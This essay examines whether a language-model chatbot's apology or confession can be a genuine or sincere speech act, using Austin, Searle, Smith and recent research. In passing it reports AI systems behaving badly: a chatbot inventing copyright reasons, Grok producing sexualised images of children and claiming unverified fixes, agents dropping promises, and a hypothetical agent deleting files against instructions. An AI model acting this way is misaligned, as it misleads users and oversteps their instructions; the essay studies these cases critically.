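# Whether an AI system's apology or confession can be sincere

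## What is an apology, and what makes one sincere?

An apology is something a person says or writes to someone they have wronged, admitting the wrong and expressing regret for it. Chatbots built on language models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, often produce sentences that look like apologies. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) gives an example from October 2024. A user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer from "the other day" had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that", that it understood how frustrating such a loss could be, and that it wanted "to help make things right", and it asked what the topic had been.

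Copilot's reply has little substance as an apology, though a customer who heard it from a shop assistant would probably take it as one and might wonder whether the assistant meant it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology* entry reports a growing consensus that an authentic apology acknowledges that the incident happened and was inappropriate, recognises responsibility for it, expresses regret and remorse, and declares an intention not to do such things again. Copilot's reply mentions "incorrect information" without saying where the information came from. Its offer to provide the correct information "this time" is the closest it comes to an admission.

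### Doing something by saying it

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin collected sentences that look like statements but that speakers use to do something other than describe the world. He complained that philosophers had long assumed a statement could only describe the world, truly or falsely. Someone who says "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth" while smashing a bottle against the stem is naming the ship, not reporting that a naming is under way. "I bet", "I promise" and "I apologise" work in the same way. Philosophers now call an act that a speaker performs by saying something a speech act.

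Austin compares "I apologise" with "he is running". "He is running" is true because the man is running, whereas a successful utterance of "I apologise" makes it true that the speaker has apologised. A person can also be sorry without saying a word, but apologising requires expressing something to someone. Austin places "I am sorry" halfway between the pure act ("I apologise") and a plain report of one's state ("I repent"), and it can do either job or both at once. As a report it can be false. "I apologise" can also go wrong, but not by being false.

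Austin calls the ways a speech act can go wrong infelicities, and he divides them into two families. A speech act needs an accepted procedure, suitable people and circumstances, and correct and complete execution. If one of these is missing, the speaker has not performed the act, and Austin calls this a misfire. For example, a bystander at a ship's launch who grabs the bottle and shouts a name of his own has not named the ship. The procedure may also require certain thoughts, feelings or intentions, and certain conduct afterwards. A speaker who does not meet these requirements has still performed the act, but has abused the procedure. Someone who promises without intending to keep the promise has still promised, but in bad faith.

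Suppose Anna borrows her neighbour Ben's bicycle without asking and leaves it unlocked outside a shop, where a thief steals it. When Ben asks about it, she says she has not seen it. If a stranger with no part in the affair apologised to Ben for it, his words would not count as an apology, however bad he felt. If Anna apologises a week later only because the landlord has threatened to evict her, she has apologised, but insincerely.

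Austin's discussion of promises gives a reason to count even an insincere apology as an apology. In Euripides' play, Hippolytus says that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not. If the real promise were an inward act, with the words as its outward sign, anyone who broke a promise could use this excuse. Austin thinks the plain saying that "our word is our bond" serves morality better. Similarly, Ben can hold Anna to what she said at the door, whatever she was feeling when she said it. People also ordinarily talk this way, since "she apologised, but she didn't mean it" makes sense.

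In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the American philosopher John Searle built this into a general scheme in which every speech act with a content expresses a psychological state. A statement expresses belief, a promise expresses an intention, and an apology expresses regret. The speaker expresses the state even when he does not have it. Searle calls having the state the sincerity condition of the act. Because a promise expresses an intention, "I promise to come, but I don't intend to" sounds odd, while "he promised to come but didn't intend to" does not.

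Course notes from Hong Kong Polytechnic University set out rules for apologising based on Searle's approach. The speaker expresses regret for a past act of his own, believes the act was bad for the hearer, and, by speaking, counts as having apologised. A separate rule requires that he actually regret the act, and this determines whether the apology is sincere. An utterance can therefore be an apology without being sincere, and a chatbot's "I apologise" could fail in either respect. It could misfire, and so not be an apology, if the system cannot perform the act or is the wrong party to perform it, or it could be an apology but an insincere one because the system regrets nothing.

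An apology takes the facts behind it for granted. In Searle's example, someone who apologises for stepping on your toe is not trying to inform you that your toe was stepped on. Copilot's reply likewise took the user's word for both the wrong answer and the $130. Austin distinguishes being mistaken about such facts from being insincere. Suppose no thief was involved, and Ben's brother had spotted the bicycle and wheeled it home. Anna's regret for losing it would then be misplaced, but she would not be insincere.

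The other complication is that very little is needed for a feeling to count as regret. *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies and Remorse in Criminal Contexts* (Smith, 2017) quotes an American defendant who told the judge that he regretted "getting in the situation that I got in" and wanted to go home to his family. There is no reason to think he was pretending, but the appeal court found that he was sorry for what he had done to himself, not to the victim. It is hard to say what was missing under Searle's bare condition. The philosopher Nick Smith wants something closer to moral regret, which means wishing one had acted otherwise because the act was wrong, and not only because it turned out badly. How sincere an apology is will therefore depend partly on what kind of regret one requires.

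### Sympathy, excuses and confessions

People also say "sorry" without apologizing. Smith (2013), in *Just Apologies*, contrasts "I am sorry your daughter died", which anyone could say in sympathy, with "I deserve blame for killing your daughter". American states differ on how much this distinction matters in court. Massachusetts does not allow expressions of sympathy after an accident to be used as evidence of liability, while Colorado's statute also covers admissions of fault.

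There is some evidence that recipients notice whether an apology includes taking responsibility. Smith reports an experiment by the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt, who asked people whether they would accept a settlement offer after an accident. 52% were inclined to accept when the other party didn't apologize, 73% when the other party apologized and took responsibility, and 35% when the other party expressed only sympathy. Compared with no apology, sympathy alone also reduced outright rejection from 43% to 25% and raised the share who were unsure from 5% to 40%, so the results don't show that it is worse than saying nothing. Being unsure seems a reasonable response to a sentence that might or might not be an apology, such as Copilot's "sorry to hear that".

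Excuses and justifications conflict with an apology in a different way. If Anna said that the lock had jammed, she would be making an excuse: the bicycle should not have been left like that, but it was not her fault. "You never ride it anyway" would be a justification, which accepts that she did it but denies that it was bad. Haratine, a philosopher at St Andrews, finds a justification in Boris Johnson's apology over a gathering at Downing Street, because the prime minister added that the event had been technically legal. Haratine argues that such additions at least deflate the apology. The word "apology" itself once meant a defence, as in Plato's *Apology*, where Socrates defends himself and admits no wrong. Smith dates the modern sense of admitting a wrong to about the sixteenth century.

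Whether a sincere apology can include an explanation is less clear. *The difference between fake and genuine apologies* (Pearls and Irritations, 2021) quotes the sociologist Nicholas Tavuchis, who defines apologising as declaring that one has no excuse, defence, justification "or explanation" for what one did. Taken strictly, this seems too severe. Smith wants the offender to give an honest account of her state of mind and motives, and Anna can hardly do that without explaining herself. The explanation becomes a problem when she uses it to shift the blame.

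A confession is a first-person admission of having done something wrong. Doubt (2017), in *How an Apology Works*, describes apology and confession as different but related. A confession need not include regret. Smith cites work on plea bargaining that distinguishes defendants who admit guilt without remorse from those who express both. A confession also does not have to reach the victim. Anna can fully confess by telling only the police, but if she has apologised only to the police, she still owes Ben an apology.

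The largest difference between an apology and a confession is that a confession can be called true or false, which is Searle's test for statement-like acts. A sincere confession would then require the speaker to believe that he did what he says he did. A false confession can be insincere, as when an innocent defendant pleads guilty because that is the safer legal strategy, or sincere, if the speaker has come to believe he is guilty.

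A chatbot can confess to a fault without apologising for it, even in a reply that includes an apology. In one exchange that Magnus and colleagues collect, a user asked a chatbot running on Meta's Llama model why it would not give links to its sources. The chatbot cited copyright and neutrality. When the user said that these reasons made no sense, it answered that its training data did not include web addresses, that it had no insight into the reasons for the policy, and that it should not have made the claims about copyright. It had confessed to giving baseless reasons, but it then apologised only for "any confusion or frustration".

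### Smith's twelve elements

Smith has the most detailed account of what a full apology would contain. He calls it the categorical apology, and Smith (2008), in *Varieties of Apologies*, describes it as the most robust, painstaking and formal of the many varieties. It has twelve elements. If Anna met all of them, it would go roughly like this:

1. A shared record of the facts. Anna says that she took the bicycle on Tuesday, left it unlocked, and knew it was gone when she denied having seen it. "I behaved badly" is too vague.
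2. Acceptance of blame. She says "it was my fault", which is more than "I'm sorry this happened to you".
3. Standing, which means being the right party to accept the blame. Anna did it, so Anna apologises. Her mother cannot do it for her.
4. Naming each harm. The taking, the loss and the lie are three harms. If she apologised only for forgetting the lock, she would be apologising for what Smith calls the "wrong wrong".
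5. Naming the principles behind the harms. People should ask before they use other people's things, and should not lie to a neighbour to get out of trouble.
6. Sharing those principles. Anna holds them herself, and thinks Ben is right to be angry.
7. Treating the victim as a moral interlocutor, someone whose judgement counts. She lets Ben question her and answer back.
8. Categorical regret. She wishes she had never taken the bicycle. She does not think that borrowing it was fine and that only the thief spoiled things.
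9. Delivery. She says all this to Ben, and not just to a friend.
10. Reform and redress. She replaces the bicycle, and she does not help herself to his things again, even when she could get away with it.
11. The right intentions. She apologises for Ben's sake and to uphold the principle she broke, not to keep her flat.
12. Fitting emotions. She feels guilt and sorrow, about as much and for about as long as the wrong deserves, and sympathy for Ben.

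If Ben had a recording of the conversation, he could check whether Anna mentioned the lie and whether she said "my fault". He could not learn from it whether she feels guilty, why she came, or whether she will reform. Smith asks the offender to keep resisting temptation over her lifetime, so a categorical apology is never quite finished when it is spoken.

Smith uses this against Robbennolt's own example of a "full" apology, in which a driver says that the accident was his fault, that he was going too fast, and that he is so sorry. The driver accepts blame and expresses regret but promises nothing, so he could do the same thing the next day and the apology would still be "full" by Robbennolt's definition. This is a serious gap for anyone deciding whether to trust the driver again, and for chatbot users, who often care most about whether the next answer will be better.

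Sources disagree about how much a missing element matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the twelve elements as validity conditions, so an apology that fails any of them is not a proper apology. Smith himself is less strict. He calls the categorical apology a "regulative ideal", a standard for judging actual apologies, and says explicitly that lesser apologies need not be meaningless or insincere. That must be right, because someone who steps on a stranger's toe does not owe them a statement of moral principles.

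Magnus and colleagues consider an intermediate reading of Smith's list, on which each element counts towards something being an apology, and anything with too few elements is an apology in name only. They think Copilot's reply would fall short by that measure. But they grant that Smith does not read his own list this way, and that on his reading it shows only that chatbots do not make the weightiest apologies. Showing that a chatbot has not apologized at all would take a different argument.

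They place the rote apology, an all-purpose formula with little or no moral content, at the opposite extreme from the categorical apology. Their example is a bank's recorded message apologising to callers on hold for the delay. The message acknowledges the delay and reaches the people affected, but does little else. Chatbots produce similar apologies. In November 2023, ChatGPT apologised to a user "if my previous response was unclear or did not meet your expectations", wording that would fit any complaint.

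Rote apologies can be useful. Smith cites a 2009 study from the Nottingham School of Economics in which 45% of aggrieved customers withdrew a complaint after receiving an electronic apology, compared with 23% of those offered cash. A rote apology differs from a ritual apology, which has value because the speaker performs a recognised form, whatever they feel. Being rote is also a different fault from being insincere. Smith describes wealthy defendants whose lawyers and apology consultants coach them in how and when to show remorse. The resulting statement may be specific and complete without the defendant meaning any of it.

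Some chatbot apologies are specific as well. A user asked Google's Gemini for a story about a surgeon, got one about a "tall, lean man", and asked why it had assumed a man. Gemini attributed this to a "subconscious bias on my part", connected it with historical stereotypes, and apologised for perpetuating them. The wording meets several of Smith's elements by saying what happened, accepting blame and naming the harm. Magnus and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even sophisticated output of this kind is "at most a rote apology". Their reason is what they take to lie behind the words, since a person who used the same words might well be sincere. It therefore helps to know roughly how a system like Gemini produces them.

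### How a language model produces an apology

A language model is a large neural network. A company first trains it on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The company then trains it on feedback about which replies are better, and this does much to form the persona that users meet, a character with a name and typical traits. To produce a reply, the software feeds the conversation so far into the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the reply is complete. After a message about a wrong answer and a lost $130, "sorry" is a likely word. Many current models also write out long reasoning in this way before they reply. Models produce recipes and mathematical proofs by the same procedure, so the procedure alone does not settle what, if anything,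 an apology expresses.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. In some models it now holds a million tokens, enough for several novels. Each running conversation or task is an instance. One trained model serves a very large number of instances at once, and what a user types in one does not appear in the windows of the others unless software puts it there. Copilot had to ask what the topic was because the complaint opened a new conversation, and the answer that had cost the money was evidently not in the window.

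Magnus and colleagues describe products in which closing a chat usually meant losing its contents, and whose free versions could not draw on earlier conversations. This is now out of date for the main assistants. During 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude features that draw on a user's past conversations, and ChatGPT's free users got a lighter version. The software either keeps notes about the user or searches old conversations, and adds what it finds to the new chat. Systems that work on long tasks similarly keep files of notes. Users can switch such features off, and a note may leave out something that later matters.

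None of this changes the trained model, which stays the same until the company trains or releases another version. If Copilot's user complained to an assistant with memory today, the new instance might well find the earlier answer and quote it. It would have that answer as text in its context window, alongside the user's complaint.

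## Can a language model perform the act of apologising?

An assistant that finds its earlier wrong answer in its context window can quote the answer and say sorry for it. Magnus and colleagues deny that it would then have apologised. Smith's twelve elements cannot establish this, so they rely on what they call linguistic agency, the capacities a speaker needs in order to do things with words. The argument has four steps:

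1. To assert something sincerely, a speaker must believe it and intend to communicate it.
2. Chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions, so they cannot assert anything, and a system that cannot assert cannot apologise.
3. Even if chatbots could assert, apologising is a different kind of act, and it takes agency and a social standing that asserting does not.
4. Even if chatbots had beliefs, they would not have first-person beliefs such as "I did this", and an apology needs those.

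The points about standing and first-person belief are meant to hold even if chatbots can believe and assert things. Philosophers have written much more about machine assertion than about machine apology, so most of the evidence is about beliefs and intentions.

### Beliefs and intentions

Anna's lie to Ben about the bicycle was still an assertion, so if a chatbot had no belief behind one of its sentences, that would only make the sentence insincere. To show that the chatbot had asserted nothing, one would have to show that it cannot believe anything at all. Williams and Bayne (2024) make this stronger objection in *Chatting with Bots*. They quote the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that asserting involves deciding to say something that "does or does not mirror what you believe". On that view, a machine that cannot believe anything cannot assert anything, and so cannot lie.

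Magnus and colleagues support their claim that chatbots have no beliefs by citing a 2021 paper in which the linguist Emily Bender and others argue that a language model produces text without any intention to communicate or any picture of the world or the reader. Later experiments make this hard to accept as it stands. Williams and Bayne describe one by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns of internal activity in two of Meta's Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. A person's beliefs similarly track how things are and guide what the person says.

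The evidence for intentions is thinner. Eric Todd and colleagues found compact internal states that represent a task, such as translating from English to Spanish or finding the opposite of a word. They could start the task by setting such a state, or interrupt it by disturbing the state, across many different input texts. Having such a state is a little like having an aim, but it is far from intending that Ben should know one is sorry.

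Williams and Bayne conclude only that models probably have representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like". Magnus and colleagues are "less sanguine", and quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's remark that such systems are "fundamentally not like ourselves". That may well be true, but it does not refute Marks and Tegmark, because a system could be very unlike a person and still have states that function partly as beliefs do. The argument that models make no assertions because they have no beliefs therefore looks weak. But a state that tracks the truth of simple factual statements still falls short of a belief that one has wronged somebody.

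The way people criticise chatbots also suggests that they take chatbots to be asserting things. When a model without access to a calendar tells a user "The meeting is at 3 PM", the paper *The Polite Liar* (2025) counts this as an assertion that claims knowledge and faults it for having no justification. That complaint would make no sense if the model had asserted nothing, and nobody makes it about a fictional meeting in a short story the user asked for. Williams and Bayne add that chatbots defend their statements when challenged and withdraw them when shown to be wrong, as people who assert things should.

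Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn have a different objection, which does not depend on beliefs. They think a speaker can assert something only if others can sanction it for speaking badly. This requires listeners who track the speaker's credibility, and a speaker who is sensitive to this tracking and for whom losing credibility is bad. Users do track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human feedback makes some models sensitive to such judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot, because it would probably have to be conscious or care about something for that to be true. They give the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism, but no one would say that it has been punished or that it was asserting the temperature.

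This objection seems to me even more serious for apologies, because someone who apologises submits to another person's judgement and may lose something as a result.

Williams and Bayne reply that the capacity to assert comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day only partly understands the word, has a shaky grasp of other minds and has no reputation to lose. Williams and Bayne call her a "proto-asserter", someone who does more than make noise but is not yet a full asserter. They put chatbots in the same category, though with different strengths and gaps. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject such intermediate cases, holding that promising and asserting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions".

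The comparison extends easily to apologies, though Williams and Bayne make no claim about them. Parents tell small children to say sorry long before the children understand what it involves, and most people would be unsure whether this counts as an apology. The child's "sorry" is practice for later apologies, but it is less clear what a chatbot's "sorry" would be practice for.

### What apologising adds to asserting

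Several writers think that models can assert things but do little else with words. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) divides the sceptics into those who deny that models perform any genuine speech acts and those who allow only assertions. In Searle's classification of speech acts, apologies are expressives, which express a psychological state. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel used this classification in a 2023 paper to identify the acts that are inappropriate for a language model. According to *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), they included expressives on the grounds that models lack a body and a psychology.

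Magnus and colleagues class an apology as a performative, like an umpire's call or a judge's verdict, which works only if the speaker has the right position. They also quote the philosopher Jeffrey Helmreich's claim that an offender's mere assertions "cannot do the work of apologizing".

Machines may still be capable of performatives. Green and Michel describe a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The driver really has been fined, whatever the system believes, because the department has the authority to fine people and stands behind the fines the system issues. An act of this kind can require less of the machine's mind than an assertion does. It requires someone in the right position, which for an apology is the party who should take the blame. The third step of the argument therefore depends much more on who is responsible for the wrong than on language.

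The bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold fits this account. The recording has no linguistic agency, but the bank has apologised, if only by rote, because it chose the words and played them. Magnus and colleagues call chatbot output "at most a rote apology", which raises the same question of who is apologising. A company that stands behind the output may have apologised, but if nobody stands behind it, it is hard to see how the output is even a rote apology.

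Engineers who study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, already judge promises by similarly outward signs. *Empty Commitments* (2026) counts an agent's promise as a commitment owed to the user and asks whether the agent has the tools and memory to keep it, regardless of what the agent believes or feels. For example, an agent that cannot act after its reply has ended cannot keep a promise to remind the user of something tomorrow.

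A promise is also owed to a particular person, who can release the promiser from it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether models respect this in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept promises even after the right person had released them, while larger models, and models that reasoned before replying, dropped promises when anyone directly told them they could. These models could produce the words of a promise without reliably tracking whom they owed it to. A similar weakness would matter for apologies, which are owed to the person wronged, who may not be the person typing.

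The title of Magnus and colleagues' paper calls chatbot apologies "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced with indifference to the truth. Magnus and colleagues concede that the term does not strictly apply, because an apology is not true or false. But an apology presupposes an account of who did what to whom, and that account can be wrong. They suggest that an apology made without regard to whether the account is accurate might count as bullshit in a wider sense.

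### Beliefs about oneself

Suppose Anna read an anonymous account of a woman who took a neighbour's bicycle and lied about it, and didn't realise that she was the woman. She might condemn the woman and pity the neighbour but still see no reason to apologise, because to apologise she has to recognise that she was the one who did it.

Magnus and colleagues doubt that a chatbot can have first-person beliefs. It produces the word "I" because its training text is full of other people's first-person sentences, and repeating those does not give it such beliefs. Someone who hears a friend say "I am angry" does not conclude that he himself is angry. They called such beliefs in chatbots "implausible" in an earlier draft, but in the later version they say more cautiously that it is "difficult to see how" chatbots could have them.

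In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested whether models can tell their own messages from those of others. Chat software labels each message in the context window as coming from the user, the model, or the "system", which supplies background instructions. The researchers placed the same text under each label in turn, so that only its apparent source differed.

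In 13 of 25 openly available models, internal activity distinguished text labelled as the model's own from other text. Seven of those 13 also correctly attributed the message to themselves when asked. When asked who wrote a message, one of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for others. No model without this internal difference correctly identified its own messages.

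The researchers then edited the mark in six of the models that had it. Removing it made the models stop claiming to have written their own messages. Adding it to a user's message made them more likely to claim they had written that message, though the size of the effect varied widely. In several models, the edits also changed which part the model played in a guessing game where the right move depended on who had written a message, even though nobody asked the model who wrote it.

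So some models keep track of which words are theirs and use this to decide what to do. This goes beyond echoing other people's use of "I" and counts against the claim that chatbots cannot track the first person. However, 18 of the 25 models failed to recognise their own messages, and the test does not measure experience, which Li and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Magnus and colleagues ask for "self awareness", and they could reply that being able to read a label does not amount to it.

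The mark also depends on how the text is labelled, not on who wrote it. If someone pasted in a cruel message under the model's label, a model of this kind would presumably treat the message as its own and might then apologise for something it never wrote. People can also come to believe they did things they did not do, but it usually takes more than a changed label.

### Make-believe

Even if chatbots cannot literally perform speech acts, users may do well to pretend that they can. The philosopher Fintan Mallory proposes this for assertion, drawing on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In Walton's theory, a game of make-believe has props, which are real things, and a content, which is what the players imagine about them. A child who pretends a couch is a fire engine cares about the content and could use a bathtub instead. Someone who tells a friend to look up from Orion's belt cares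 about the props, because they are using an imagined hunter to help the friend find a real part of the sky.

Mallory compares talking with a chatbot to using the constellation Orion, which a stargazer pretends is a hunter. The user pretends that the chatbot is telling her something, and through this pretence she learns about the world. Neither she nor the stargazer needs to be aware of pretending. Magnus and colleagues accept this account of assertion for the sake of argument, but they think it fails for apologies. A user who pretends that the chatbot is sorry imagines something about the chatbot and learns nothing about anything else. They compare this to a computer game character apologising to the player for forgetting her real birthday. The player can play along, but it is hard to say what she would gain by it outside the game.

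One weakness in this reply is that the chatbot is itself part of the world, and users have reason to want to know about it. Ben wants an apology from Anna partly because he would learn something about her from it. Williams and Bayne point out that Mallory himself thinks users gain some knowledge of a chatbot's "internal workings" from the pretence. Magnus and colleagues also allow that apologies could be informative if a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. Their objection would then apply only to some chatbots.

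Even so, a chatbot could convey the same information without apologising. "The earlier answer was wrong, and the mistake could be expensive" gives the user all the information she needs, and she only has to pretend that the chatbot is asserting it. An apology takes its facts for granted, so also pretending that the chatbot is sorry adds little that she can use. Magnus and colleagues therefore seem right that make-believe helps much less with apologies than with assertions, even if apologies can sometimes carry information.

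Williams and Bayne object more generally that, on Mallory's view, there is no deep difference between chatbots and calculators, except that chatbots make better props. If models have belief-like states that affect what they say, there is a real difference, and users who treat a chatbot as a speaker are not only pretending.

### Apologies in character

Shanahan and two colleagues proposed a related view in *Role play with large language models* (2023), in which the model does the pretending, or something like it. A model trained on an enormous variety of human writing can continue a text in the voice of almost any character, and a chatbot is such a model playing a helpful assistant. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. An honest human player settles on an object at the start, but a model need not, so if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object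 that fits all the earlier replies equally well.

Characters can apologise sincerely within a story. If a thief in a computer game apologises to the player's character for robbing him, the script can make it clear that the thief means it. The wrong, the victim and the regret all belong to the same fiction. But Copilot's user said he had lost $130 of real money. Suppose an actor knocks a spectator's glasses to the floor during a play and begs her pardon in the voice of a medieval duke. The duke may be sincere, but the actor has not yet apologised to her.

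An actor can apologise as himself after the performance, but on the role-play view a language model has no voice of its own, because everything it produces is in some character. An apology from the assistant character is then the only kind the system can give, and whether that is good enough depends on how real the assistant is. One could argue that the assistant gave the wrong answer in the same sense in which it now apologises, so the apology at least comes from the character that did the wrong. It would be odd to blame Copilot for the answer and then dismiss its apology because Copilot is only a character.

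The twenty-questions example raises a harder problem. If a second run of the same conversation produced an excuse instead of an apology, neither reply would represent what the character really thinks any better than the other. An apology could be sincere in character only if the character were stable enough to have the attitude that the words express. This stability of the persona varies between models, and researchers can test it.

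Magnus and colleagues object that most users are not playing a game, since they ask chatbots about real things and the companies encourage them to take the character seriously. Replika, an app that offers artificial friends, advertises itself as "the AI companion who cares". A user who believes this will not treat an apology from Replika as make-believe.

### Grok's apology

An apology by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, became international news at the turn of 2026. Grok answers users publicly on the social network X. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it complied. On 28 December it generated and posted a sexualised image of two young girls. It later posted a note addressed to "Dear Community", which The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* dates to three days after the image. Grok wrote that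 it deeply regretted the incident, which it called "a failure in safeguards", that it was sorry "for any harm caused", and that xAI was reviewing the matter.

Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* recounts that Grok wrote the note after a user with no evident connection to the case told it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok wrote that some people had got upset over an image, "big deal", that it was "just pixels", and that anyone who couldn't handle innovation should log off. This note was signed "Unapologetically, Grok". Other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*.

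Many newspapers and broadcasters reported the first note as an apology and left out the request. User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability* lists The Guardian, The Hill and Newsweek among the outlets that quoted Grok as apologising. Reuters presented Grok as explaining what had gone wrong, in a headline that CP24 also ran, *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026). Meanwhile, xAI answered questions from Reuters with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children* reports the same reply.

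Techdirt argues that no language model ever admits, confesses or apologises, because it only produces plausible text in response to a query. The newsletter essay *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* agrees, and adds that headlines saying Grok apologised do harm because they lead readers to think someone at xAI has found the problem and is dealing with it, while the people who made the decisions answer no questions.

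The critics are clearly right about the note. A request to write an apology is a request for a piece of writing, and a speechwriter who drafts an apology for a minister has not apologised for anything. The defiant note was also a piece of writing. The user's request had changed between the two notes, but nothing about the girls or the image had. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that Grok apologised and then took it back, or that either note showed its true attitude.

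Their general conclusion needs more support than this. People can also write both a heartfelt apology and a defiant one on request, and they can still apologise on other occasions. An apology is still an apology when somebody has asked for it, and Ben may well have to ask Anna for one. Sentience cannot be the whole test either, because companies and governments apologise through people with the authority to speak for them.

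The Daily Beast's headline had X itself admitting to the images, but Grok had no authority to make that admission for the company. The philosopher Philip Nickel has suggested that a machine can speak on someone's behalf, as a young girl does when her father sends her to the shop for flour and the request she makes is really his. Several reports treated Grok as speaking for xAI in this way, but the company had not authorised it to do so, and its only message to reporters was the automatic one. Ori Freiman sees a general difficulty here, because a chatbot produces sentences without direct human involvement, and usually no particular person is speaking through them. Two attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the images in November 2026, as Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports.

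Another of Grok's posts is harder to dismiss as text written on request. Landymore, in *Elon Musk After His Grok AI Did Disgusting Things to Literal Children*, describes a user who had spent days flagging the images to Grok and who, as far as the account shows, had not asked for an apology or an admission. Grok thanked the user and replied, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Read in the ordinary way, the reply is a doubtful assertion about what xAI was doing. Landymore thinks such statements are "almost certainly complete hokum", and Techdirt cites a count by the magazine *Wired* the following Tuesday, which found at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. If Grok admitted anything here, it did so on the company's behalf and apparently without knowing whether it was true.

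The apologies that Magnus and colleagues collect are closer to this reply than to the note. Copilot's user complained about losing money and Gemini's user asked why the surgeon was a man, but neither told the chatbot to apologise. A chatbot always replies to some input, so an "unprompted" apology can only mean one that nobody asked for, and the Grok notes give very little evidence about apologies of that kind. To learn more, one would have to repeat the same complaint many times in different words and see whether the chatbot consistently apologises when the complaint is justified and doesn't when it is not.

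## Is the system that apologises the one that did the wrong?

A chatbot that apologised only when a complaint was justified could still be the wrong party to apologise. Two of Smith's twelve elements are relevant here: accepting blame and having the standing to accept it. With a language model, it is hard to say even what would count as the offender.

Suppose Maya, a freelance translator, asks an AI agent on Monday to free up space on her computer and tells it to leave her invoices alone. The agent deletes the invoices. On Tuesday she opens a new session and complains. The software loads Monday's log into the context window, and the new instance replies, "I deleted your invoices after you told me not to. It was my fault, and I'm sorry." We can confirm the instruction and the deletion from the log, but not whether "I" and "my" are the right words.

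Philosophers have recently begun to ask what an AI system's "I" could refer to. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare this answer with several others. They point out that the question arises even for someone who regards talk of machine minds as a useful fiction, and that it matters for responsibility because we hold individuals responsible only for their own actions.

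### Four candidates

The narrowest candidate for the wrongdoer is the instance. If one instance ran a delete command on Monday and another apologises on Tuesday, the second did not exist when the command ran. On this view, the second instance is like a nurse on the morning shift who reads in the notes about the night shift's mistake. She can apologise on behalf of the ward, but it would be false for her to say "it was my fault".

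One conversation may run on a server in New York, then in Texas, then in California, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think of an instance as the model running on one conversation, wherever the computing happens, rather than as a piece of hardware. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, compares this to an Amazon shopping cart, which is real and can be returned to even though machines around the world run it.

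The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks even this is too generous. In his view, only the transcript and the unchanging model connect one step of a conversation to the next, and the impression of a lasting speaker is an illusion. If he is right, Monday's agent could not have apologised for itself even a minute after the deletion. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that a character may have a continuous psychology even when several instances produce it. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model stores intermediate results as it processes each token and draws on them for every later token. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier ones. Some of what these links carry resembles a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", an internal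 state for "rabbit" was active before the line began, and the line ended with that word.

When a conversation moves to another server, the stored results usually stay behind. The new server runs the whole transcript through the same model again, so the results come out almost identical. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that this can be treated as a single instance whose states the software rebuilds from time to time. Their reasoning applies whether the gap lasts a second or a night. So if Maya reopened Monday's conversation on Tuesday, the instance that apologised would be about as continuous with the one that did the wrong as Monday's instance was with itself after a change of server. A new session with the log pasted in would have a weaker connection to Monday's instance, particularly if the log was a summary. If the company had switched to a different model overnight, that model would build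 different states from the same words, and Beckmann and Butlin would count it as a second mind. An identically worded apology could therefore come from the system that did the wrong or from a different one that had only read about it.

Copying and rollback make it even harder to identify the offender. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AI systems conceive of themselves, points out that people can copy these systems, run them in parallel and roll them back to earlier states. Maya could reopen Monday's conversation in two windows and receive two apologies, each equally entitled to count as the offender's. She could also roll the conversation back to just before the deletion, and that instance would have nothing to apologise for, even though the invoices would still be gone.

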